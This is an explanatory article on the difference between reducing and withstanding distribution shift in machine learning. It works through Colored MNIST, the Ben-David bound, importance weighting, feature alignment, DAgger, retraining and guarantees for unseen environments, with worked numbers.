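# Robustness to unseen distribution shift, as distinct from reducing the shift

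## What is the difference between reducing a distribution shift and withstanding it?

A machine-learning system learns from one set of data and then works on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distributions of the two. A program that reads X-rays may learn from scans taken at three hospitals and then be used at a fourth, with different scanners and patients. A car's vision system may learn from sunny streets and then have to work in snow. Accuracy often drops in such cases, sometimes enough to make the system useless.

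Engineers can shrink the difference, for instance by collecting scans from the fourth hospital and training on those too, or they can leave it and try to build a predictor that works in conditions nobody has sampled. The second approach is the aim of a research field called domain generalisation. The two approaches need different data and rest on different assumptions, and a good score on one is weak evidence of success at the other.

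### Environments, risk and ordinary training

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels: one hospital, one camera, one patient. A predictor $f$ turns an input $X$ into a guess $f(X)$ at the label $Y$, and a loss function $\ell$ scores how bad the guess is. The risk of the predictor in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

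If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. It can't be computed exactly, because the distribution is known only through samples. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). When the examples come from several environments, ERM pools them and ignores which environment each came from.

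ERM assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Dataset builders have sometimes made this true themselves. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, was drawn from an archive of digits written by many people under different conditions. As Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, its compilers shuffled the images so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This removed the shift but discarded information about which features of a digit stay the same from one writer to the next. Data from a laboratory and a hospital ward are not shuffled together in this way, so a model trained in one and used in the other still faces the shift.

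### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution over inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor moves. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, give these definitions, to which everyday cases are easy to find:

- Covariate shift: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays. Snow changes what a street looks like to a car's camera, but a picture of a pedestrian is still a picture of a pedestrian.
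- Label shift: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ stays. In winter more of a clinic's patients have influenza, while influenza itself produces the same symptoms as in summer.
- Concept shift: $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ stays. Two people receive the same shop newsletters, and one of them marks as spam what the other reads.

Covariate shift does damage for two reasons, even though the right answer to any given input has not changed. First, as Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) note in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, a model that cannot capture the true relation exactly can only approximate it, and the approximation suits the region where the training inputs lay. Second, further out, where there were no training inputs, the data does not determine what the model will do.

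Label shift mostly makes a model's predicted probabilities wrong. Suppose a set of symptoms is ten times as common among people with influenza as among people without it. If 2% of summer patients have influenza, a patient with those symptoms has about a 17% chance of having it. If 20% of winter patients have it, the chance rises to about 71%. A model trained on summer patients will therefore predict probabilities that are far too low in winter, even though it has correctly learned how much more common the symptoms are among people with influenza.

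Pure concept shift is the hardest of the three to detect with little effort, because the distribution of inputs stays the same and only new labels can reveal the change.

Real shifts usually mix these kinds. Xiao and Snoek also list conditional shift, in which $p(y)$ stays the same and $p(x \mid y)$ changes. They report that the large majority of methods in their area address only covariate shift.

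### What the learner has to work with

The settings researchers study differ mainly in which data are available and when. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sorts learning problems this way. The table follows its scheme for three settings and adds test-time adaptation as Xiao and Snoek describe it.

| Setting | Data available in training | Use of deployment data afterwards |
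|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labelled data from one environment | None; deployment is assumed to be the same environment |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled data from one or more environments, plus data (usually unlabelled) from the deployment environment | None needed |
| Test-time adaptation | Labelled data from the training environments only | The model adjusts to unlabelled inputs as they arrive |
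| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from the training environments only, usually several | None; the model stays fixed |

Domain generalisation is the most demanding setting for the learner because it provides no data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that one must therefore assume that some statistical property holds both there and in the training environments, and methods differ in which property they assume. Adaptation uses data from the new environment instead, but someone has to collect it. Muandet and colleagues object that in medicine the whole process would start again with every new patient. By contrast, Xiao and Snoek criticise domain generalisation, arguing that a fixed model gets worse as the new environment moves further from the training environments.

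The field took shape around 2011. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared popular image collections by training classifiers on one and testing them on another. One classifier recognised people with 99.6% accuracy on the collection it was trained on and 11.8% on a different one, according to the survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021). *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) stated the learning problem formally. Its motivating example was sorting blood cells. Experts had marked by hand which cells of past patients were of the wanted type, and a program had to do the same for a new patient, whose cells would be distributed differently. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) states that the predictor may use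 the new patient's unlabelled cells before labelling them, so the original problem is closer to what is now called test-time adaptation. Muandet and colleagues coined the name "domain generalization" in 2013. The current definition is stricter and allows the predictor to learn only from the training environments. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026), for example, uses this definition.

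### Changing the data or changing the predictor

Reducing a shift means bringing the training and deployment distributions closer together. Engineers can change the training distribution by adding or reweighting data, or change the deployment distribution, for example by giving the fourth hospital the same scanners as the first three. Withstanding a shift means changing the predictor so that it does well even though the two distributions are as far apart as before.

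A single technique can be described both as reducing a shift and as withstanding it. Data augmentation, for example, means training on altered copies of the examples, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured images. It is correct to say that the copies widen the training distribution until it covers the deployment environment, and also that they make the predictor insensitive to cropping and colour. Both descriptions also fit methods that transform data from different environments until their distributions match. In domain adaptation, the match is between training data and deployment data. Muandet and colleagues instead match the training environments with one another, and hope that the result carries over to a new environment.

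A practical test is whether the training data included anything resembling the deployment environment. If it did, at least part of any success comes from a smaller shift. In Rotated MNIST, for example, the environments are digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, and the experimenter trains on five of the angles and tests on the sixth. Adding randomly rotated copies to the training data would put digits at the sixth angle into the training set, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat rotation as off-limits on this dataset. A high score obtained that way would show that the experimenter had guessed the shift correctly, but it would be little evidence of robustness to a shift that nobody had guessed.

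On photographs they allow augmentation, including random changes of colour and turning one image in ten grey, and they note that it can matter a great deal when it approximates the variation between environments. If the test environment consists of pencil sketches, a grey photograph is closer to a sketch than a colour photograph is, though it is still a photograph. Resemblance is therefore a matter of degree, and the test often gives a partial answer.

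It seems best to count test-time adaptation among the methods that reduce the shift because, like them, it depends on having data from the new environment. The original training uses no deployment data, but the method then adjusts the model to deployment inputs before predicting, which is a second round of learning.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues use the example of cows and camels to explain why ERM can fail. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well in training by recognising the landscape, and then misclassify a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is a stable feature because its relation to the label stays the same across environments, while the landscape is an unstable feature.

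Colored MNIST, which they introduced in the same paper, reduces the story to two features with known statistics. They built it as follows:

1. Give each digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the predictor has to guess. Shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time, in every environment.
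3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colours with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Colour thus agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. The two training environments are the same size (30,000 images each, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020)), so colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data.

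| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Pooled training data | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from colour | 20% | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| Predict from shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

ERM uses only the pooled error rates, 15% for colour and 25% for shape, so it favours colour. Using both features does not change this. When colour and shape indicate the same label, it doesn't matter which one the classifier follows. When they conflict, the odds are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, for colour and 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, for shape. The two features are independent given the label, so colour is right in about 65% of conflicts. The best possible classifier for the pooled data therefore always follows colour, and it is wrong on 90% of test examples.

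Trained networks come close to this. With ERM, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, where chance is 50%. (A training accuracy above 85% presumably means the network memorised some images.) A network trained on the same digits in grey, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% at test. The shape was therefore learnable, but nothing in the ERM objective favoured using it over colour.

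The shift does not fit any of the three basic kinds. If the two labels are equally common, $p(y)$ stays at one half while colour given the label changes, which Xiao and Snoek call conditional shift. The right answer for a given image also changes. A red 7 has label 1 with a probability of 94% in the pooled training data and 25% at test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that this makes Colored MNIST unusual. In the other six datasets they use, the environment changes how the images look but probably not the correct label, so a method that succeeds on Colored MNIST has solved a problem that may not arise in those datasets.

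In this example, the two responses can also produce different predictors. Suppose an engineer reduces the shift by adding labelled images from the test environment to the pool. Once these images make up more than about 13% of the data, colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time overall, and ERM switches to shape. Once they make up more than 80%, ERM switches back to colour, but now predicts 1 for green and 0 for red. That predictor is right 90% of the time in the test environment, compared with 75% for shape, but it would be wrong 90% of the time in the second training environment.

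Unlabelled test images would help less. Colour and shape point to the same label in 67.5% of the pooled training images and in 30% of the test images, so a learner could notice the change. But it could not tell from the images alone whether colour or shape had become misleading, since either would produce the same drop.

Withstanding the shift means predicting from shape, which is 75% accurate in every environment. That is ten points below the colour rule in training, and fifteen points below a predictor fitted to the test environment at test. Whether the lower accuracy is acceptable depends on how sure one is of where the system will be used and how long that environment will stay the same.

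## How can a shift be reduced, and how far does that get?

Most ways of reducing a shift use data from the environment where the system will work. Researchers call that environment the target and the training environment the source. The methods differ mainly in whether they need labels from the target, and a result from learning theory shows why those labels matter so much.

### A bound on the target error

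Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a predictor trained on the source can do on the target. For problems with two labels, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, their answer is

$$R^T(f) \le R^S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $R^S(f)$ and $R^T(f)$ are the error rates of the predictor $f$ on the source and the target. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how different the source and target inputs are, relative to the class of predictors under consideration. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single predictor in the class can reach.

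To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the predictor that reaches $\lambda$. The target error of $f$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $h^*$ disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ higher than their rate of disagreement on source inputs. Their rate of disagreement on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

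Engineers can estimate the first two terms without target labels. They measure the source error on labelled source data, and they estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. But $\lambda$ depends on target labels, and if $\lambda$ is large, no predictor in the class works well in both environments.

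Colored MNIST shows that the bound can be uninformative when $\lambda$ is large. Suppose the class contains every rule based on colour and shape. The colour rule and the shape rule disagree on 32.5% of the pooled training images and 70% of the test images. No other pair of rules has a larger difference between these two rates, so the divergence term is 0.375. The shape rule has an error of 25% on both sets, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The bound on test error is then 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025 for colour and 1.125 for shape. Both exceed 1, the highest possible error rate, so they don't constrain the test error. The bound is also lower for colour, although the colour rule's actual test error is 90% and the shape rule's is 25%. With the features fixed, only the source error depends on the predictor, so choosing the predictor with the lowest bound is the same as ERM.

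### Collecting labelled data from the target

The most direct remedy is to collect labelled examples from the target and add them to the training set. Suppose a share $p$ of the Colored MNIST training data comes from the reversed test environment. The threshold of about 13%, beyond which ERM switches from colour to shape, follows from colour's agreement with the label in the pool:

$$0.85(1-p) + 0.10p = 0.85 - 0.75p$$

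This equals shape's 75% at $p = 0.10/0.75$. With 60,000 original training images, the engineer needs about 9,200 labelled images from the reversed environment.

An engineer with only 1,000 such images could count each one about nine times. Ben-David and colleagues analyse this kind of weighting, in which training minimises $\alpha$ times the target error plus $1-\alpha$ times the source error. The weighted error differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)+\lambda\right)$, so the shift matters less as $\alpha$ approaches 1. But a high $\alpha$ also makes the estimate noisier, because it then depends on a few target examples. The best $\alpha$ depends on the divergence and on how much source and target data there is.

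Target labels help with every kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the target doesn't change again after the labels are collected. For example, in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent a robot along the shelves of Stanford's East Asia Library for two weeks to photograph books and identify them with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Many of the titles were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and some labels were faded or partly hidden. After the model was fine-tuned on images from 2,103 shelves, its accuracy at identifying books rose from 32.0% to 71.8%.

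Labelling the photographs took almost no human work. The library's catalogue lists which books belong in each section, though some are on loan or in storage. The model read each photograph with the list of candidates in its prompt, and software kept the photograph only if the predicted titles matched catalogue entries in roughly the right order. This filter probably under-represents the hardest books, since it discards images that the model could not read even with the list. The new data also raised accuracy on general tests of reading text in images, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. Few deployments have a catalogue like this to check labels against, so the same gain would usually require more human work.

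### Importance weighting

Without target labels, an engineer can still make the labelled source data resemble the target by giving each example a weight. For covariate shift the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the input distributions of the source and the target. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both, the weighted average loss on the source equals the risk on the target. Suppose 80% of the patients in the training data are under 65, against 30% at the new hospital. Each younger patient then gets a weight of 0.375 and each older one a weight of 3.5. The method needs labelled source data and enough unlabelled target inputs to estimate the ratio. For label shift the weights use label frequencies instead. If influenza goes from 2% of patients to 20%, each influenza patient counts ten times and everyone else about 0.8 times.

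Weighting makes estimates noisier because a few examples account for much of the total weight. In the hospital example, 1,000 weighted patients give an estimate about as precise as 390 unweighted ones would. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for the method. The guarantee assumes that the relation of label to input is the same in both environments, and it gets weaker as the two input distributions diverge. Weighting also can't make up for missing data in regions where the source has no examples.

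The assumption fails in Colored MNIST, and weighting makes the problem worse. Images whose colour and shape indicate different labels are more common in the test environment, so they get a weight of about 2.2, while the others get about 0.4. But in the training data, colour predicts the label correctly for 65% of these conflicting images. In the weighted data, colour is therefore correct 74% of the time and shape only 53%, a wider gap than the 85% and 75% before weighting.

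Adaptation can fail even under true covariate shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) places points along a line and assigns them alternately to the source, where every label is 0, and the target, where every label is 1. No point occurs in both environments, so the right label for a given point never changes. The two sets of points are spread almost identically, so the divergence is tiny. Yet a rule with a single cut-off that fits the source predicts 0 nearly everywhere and is wrong on nearly every target point, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. The paper also constructs two tasks that look identical to the learner, where weighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

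An engineer can also pick the wrong correction. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, Roschewitz and colleagues showed that recalibrating a model for a change in how common a disease is can make its probabilities worse if the shift is actually covariate shift.

### Aligning feature distributions

Another approach is meant to shrink the divergence directly, by learning features whose distribution is the same in both environments. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one network turns inputs into features, a second predicts labels from those features, and a third predicts which environment each input came from. Training adjusts the first network to lower the second network's error and raise the third's. This requires labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs.

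The danger is that new features also change $\lambda$. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that discarding information to bring the environments closer can add an error that nobody can observe, since observing it would take target labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single number as input:

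1. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2.
2. The rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either environment, so $\lambda$ is 0.
3. Now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence is 0.
4. In the new features, the source label is 1 above 1/2 and the target label is 1 below 1/2. Any prediction that is right for one environment is wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

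A predictor that fits the source perfectly is then wrong on every target example.

The same thing can happen in Colored MNIST. If the two labels are equally common, half the images are red in every environment, so colour has the same distribution everywhere. So does shape, and only the combination of the two differs. A method that aligns features can therefore reduce the divergence by dropping either one, and it drops shape because that gives the lower source error. The divergence falls from 0.375 to 0, but the test error is 90%. Restricting the rules to colour alone raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.95.

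Alignment also fails under label shift. If the features have the same distribution in summer and winter, the predictor must predict influenza equally often in both seasons. When 2% of summer patients and 20% of winter patients have it, the error rates for the two seasons must add up to at least 18 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this type, which grows with the difference in label frequencies. They also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digits with different label frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory but could have other causes.

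Two further results suggest that the problem occurs in more than one construction. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier measurement in which the best joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on those of ResNet-50, an ordinary pretrained image network. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a problem where plain training on the source generalizes to the target, but alignment produces a classifier worse than random guessing. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) puts that classifier's accuracy at 20% at most.

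Alignment is best suited to covariate shift in which the environments differ only in details irrelevant to the label, such as a scanner's contrast. The engineer has to know from another source whether that is the case.

### Domain randomisation in simulators

Robot developers often train in a simulator, where data are easy to collect and crashes do no harm. The shift is then the difference between the simulator and reality. In domain randomisation, developers randomly vary simulator settings such as lighting, textures, friction and the weight of objects during training, so that the real world may fall within the range of variation. The method requires an adjustable simulator. It doesn't require real data, but real measurements help developers choose the ranges.

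Varying the training environment fails when the real environment differs in a way that the developers' variations did not cover. If friction in training ranges from that of carpet to that of dry tile, a wet floor is outside the range, and a simulator that models only rigid objects cannot simulate a towel at any setting. Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, say that synthetic variation in general covers real variation incompletely and can introduce artefacts of its own.

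### Test-time adaptation and retraining

One common technique for test-time adaptation recalculates the averages that a network uses to normalise its internal signals, which can correct for a change in brightness or contrast. It requires batches that represent the new environment, since a run of very similar patients would distort the averages. Another technique adjusts the weights to make the model's own predictions more confident, which works if most of them are already right. In Colored MNIST, the best model for the pooled data follows colour with 65% confidence when colour and shape conflict. The adjustment would push that confidence towards certainty, even though colour is wrong in 96% of those conflicts in the test environment.

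Periodic retraining means training the model again on recent data once labels are available. It can handle concept shift if the near future resembles the recent past. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and average performance over a period. Recalibration costs less and adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking of cases. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares policies for a loan model, including both of these options. Recalibration may be enough if defaults only become more common, but it can't help if the signs of a bad loan change.

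In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test retraining. They simulated deploying a model that predicts death within two weeks, and updated it whenever a statistical test on its outputs indicated a shift. They report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, this raised the model's AUROC by 0.44 compared with a version that was never updated. AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A gain that large is hard to believe, because it would mean that the version without updates scored at most 0.56, although the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the five groups of diagnoses for which they discuss results.

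They also found that training on longer periods made the model forget what it had learned earlier. Fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals steadily worsened results at academic hospitals, so reducing the shift for one environment increased it for another.

### Shifts that a system causes itself

A robot's actions determine what it meets next, whereas in all the cases so far the inputs come from outside. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates a task and the learner trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, to copy the expert. The demonstrations contain only states that the expert reached, so one mistake can put the robot in a state that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely.

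*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound for a policy that imitates an expert. If the policy differs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $\varepsilon T^2$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because a mistake can happen at any step and can increase the loss at all the steps that follow.

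With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 100, the largest possible loss over 100 steps. The loss is usually smaller. A robot that never recovers from its first mistake spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average. For a published example in which each output becomes the next input, the formula that Ross and colleagues cite gives an average of about 29 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes did not affect later steps.

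Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best on validation.

The extra cost is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on the states the learner's own policies reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, with $u = 1$, the bound falls from 100 to about 1 plus the constant.

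This requires an expert who is available to label the states that an imperfect policy reaches. Some policy in the class must also be accurate on all of those states, which may be harder than copying the expert on the states the expert visits. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. Most importantly, the expert must be able to recover quickly from a mistake. If one wrong action sends a car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again of order $\varepsilon T^2$.

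Current robotics work mostly uses a looser version, described in *RePO-VLA* (2026), in which the expert supplies a corrective sequence of actions after something has gone wrong instead of labelling every state. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this to a two-armed robot folding clothes in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*. With demonstrations alone, success reached 84% at 120 hours of data and was 82% at 160 hours. In a separate experiment, three rounds of corrections raised a weaker model's success from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. The different starting points rule out a direct comparison, but the pattern is what the theory predicts if the remaining failures occur in states that experts never reach. The tests varied the garments and the robot's starting position only slightly, so the corrections dealt with the robot's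 own mistakes, not a new kind of home.

### What collection costs

Corrections can be very efficient. In *FlowDAgger* (2026), ten of them raised a robot's success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%. But someone has to stand by to give them. In *Recova* (2026), a person had to take over in seven of the eight episodes in the first round of one task, but in none of the seven in the fourth round. A program could replace the person, but *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) notes that a program can complete a task and still produce poor training data, for instance because it always moves in much the same way.

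Labels also take time to arrive. The Toronto model predicts death within two weeks, so an update has to wait at least that long for the outcomes of the model's latest predictions. Training and testing the update add to the delay, and as *When to Retrain* (2026) points out, the old model keeps making predictions in the meantime.

Some data are dangerous to collect. DAgger has to let an imperfect policy act to find out where it goes wrong, which is acceptable for a robot folding shirts but not for one driving in traffic. Ross and colleagues let the expert control some steps in early rounds, but that share has to shrink towards zero on average for their guarantee to hold. Collecting the data in a simulator avoids the danger but brings back the gap between simulation and reality.

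Finally, some environments do not exist when the system is trained, though broad web data may happen to include something similar. Subasri and colleagues trained their model on admissions from 2010 to 2018, before any hospital could have collected records of COVID-19 patients. Their monitoring detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

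## What can be promised about environments nobody has seen?

Any promise about how a model will perform in an unseen environment has to rest on an assumption about how that environment resembles earlier ones. Before the pandemic, for example, a promise about COVID-19 patients would have had to assume something about how they resembled earlier patients. Take any predictor $f$ for a problem with two labels, however it was trained. There is a possible environment where the inputs look exactly like the training inputs but the correct label is always the opposite of what $f$ predicts, so its error rate is 100%. Another predictor would do well there, but it would fail completely in the environment where its own predictions are always reversed.

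Even if the right label for a given input never changes, a new environment could consist entirely of inputs that $f$ gets wrong. The training data can't rule this out if they contain no examples like those inputs. A guarantee therefore needs a further assumption that links unseen environments to seen ones.

### Three assumptions and their objectives

Blanchard, Lee and Scott assumed in 2011 that every environment, seen or unseen, is an independent random draw from one source. Formally, the source is a probability distribution $Q$ over environments. In their blood-cell example, it would be the population of patients. The usual aim is the lowest average risk:

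$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}\left[R^e(f)\right]$$

A low average can hide complete failures. As Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, a predictor with an average error of 25% might be perfect in three quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest. They therefore fix a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable error and ask that the predictor exceed it in at most a small share $\gamma$ of environments:

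$$\Pr_{e \sim Q}\left[R^e(f) > \tau\right] \le \gamma$$

Alternatively, an engineer can drop the randomness, state a set $\mathcal{U}$ of environments, and assume only that the new one belongs to it. Since it may be the worst member, the objective is

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{U}} R^e(f)$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the general name for training of this kind. The set $\mathcal{U}$ often consists of all mixtures of the training environments, such as a hospital with 30% of its patients from one known population and 70% from another. A mixture's risk is the average of the training environments' risks, weighted in the same proportions, so it never exceeds the largest of them. Larger sets also include environments that are not mixtures. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* treats the problem as a game against an adversary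 who reweights known subgroups. It proves that extrapolating takes far more computation than interpolating, although the two are statistically about equally hard. It also proves that ERM, possibly with added noise, achieves the best possible worst case in both tasks.

The third assumption is that environments share a causal mechanism. Suppose age and smoking affect whether a patient has a disease, and the disease affects what a doctor prescribes. Hospitals may differ in their patients' ages and in their prescribing habits, but the probability of disease given age and smoking is the same everywhere. A predictor should then use age and smoking and ignore prescriptions. If the causes are not known in advance, the learner can look for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which one final classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment:

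$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

Arjovsky and colleagues gave the objective this form. The causal assumption covers even extreme changes, provided they don't alter the mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee the same error rate everywhere. If the disease is hard to predict among smokers, the predictor will make more errors at a hospital with more smokers, although no other predictor using the same two causes could do better there. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) note in *Finding lost DG* that causal analyses support stronger claims than statistical ones but apply only where their causal assumptions hold. One analysis they cite also assumes unlimited data in every training environment.

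The three assumptions have different consequences for the reversed test environment of Colored MNIST. If the source produces reversed colours in 5% of environments, a predictor that follows colour can satisfy the threshold objective with $\gamma$ at 5%. In any mixture of the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time, so the set of mixtures excludes the test environment. The causal assumption covers the test environment because the label depends on shape in the same way everywhere and only the colouring changes.

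### Testing a finished predictor

With random environments, it is easy to calculate what a test can establish. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and counts it as failing in an environment if its error rate there exceeds 30%. The developer tests it on $n$ new environments, drawn at random from the source. If the model would fail in a share $\gamma$ or more of all environments, the probability that it passes all $n$ tests is at most $(1-\gamma)^n$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so

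$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\gamma)}$$

For $\gamma = 10\%$, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the developer needs 29 environments without a failure. For $\gamma = 1\%$, it is 298.1, so the developer needs 299. With a single failure among the 29, the test no longer supports the 10% claim. A plan that allows one failure needs 46 environments to support that claim with the same confidence.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, how many parameters it has or how much the environments differ. But it requires enough labelled data from each environment to tell a pass from a failure. With 100 labelled examples, a measured error rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

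The developer must also settle on one model before the test. Suppose 100 candidate models each fail in 10% of environments. On average, about five of them would pass all 29 tests by luck, and a developer who picked one of those would have learned little. To be 95% sure that none of the 100 passes every test, the developer needs 73 environments.

### The domain shattering dimension

Training chooses among far more than 100 candidates, often infinitely many. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of environments needed then depends on how many different patterns of passing and failing the candidates can produce.

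A class of predictors shatters a set of environments, at threshold $\tau$ and with margin $\alpha$, if for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ on each environment in the first group and above $\tau$ on each environment in the second. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Colored MNIST again gives a small example, with four rules: follow colour, follow colour in reverse, follow shape, and follow shape in reverse. The example uses the second training environment and the test environment, with $\tau = 0.30$ and $\alpha = 0.04$.

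| Rule | Error, second training environment | Error, test environment | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10% | 90% | pass, fail |
| Reversed colour | 90% | 10% | fail, pass |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | pass, pass |
| Reversed shape | 75% | 75% | fail, fail |

All four patterns occur, so the class shatters this pair. Shattering three environments would require eight patterns, but four rules can produce at most four, so the dimension is 2.

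Dwork and colleagues assume that some predictor in the class has an error of at most about $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment from the source. They analyse a learner that picks the predictor whose largest error over the $n$ training environments is smallest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of environments in which this predictor's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

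where $d$ is the domain shattering dimension. The proof extends the calculation for a finished predictor. A predictor that fails in more than a share $\gamma$ of environments is unlikely to pass in all $n$ of them, and $d$ limits how many distinct patterns could give another predictor a lucky pass. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of environments needed is therefore proportional to $d/\gamma$.

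A nearly matching lower bound applies to every learning method. If $d$ is 160 and $\gamma$ is 10%, the constants in its proof imply that some sources require at least 100 training environments. The lower bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold, and its proof adds a few constructed environments to the family. A developer can't use either bound to calculate how many hospitals to recruit, because the upper bound has an unspecified constant and $d$ is generally hard to compute.

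The domain shattering dimension is closely related to the VC dimension, the standard measure of a class's complexity, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension times $\log(1/\alpha)$, but it can be larger than the VC dimension. For example, rules with a single cut-off on a line have a VC dimension of 1, but Dwork and colleagues construct four environments that such rules shatter at a margin of 0.01, and seven at 0.001. In these environments, moving the cut-off slightly takes the error from just below the threshold to just above it.

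The dimension can also be much smaller. Suppose hospitals use five types of scanner, and each predictor in the class has nearly the same error at all hospitals that use the same type. The dimension is then at most 5, even if the class consists of large neural networks.

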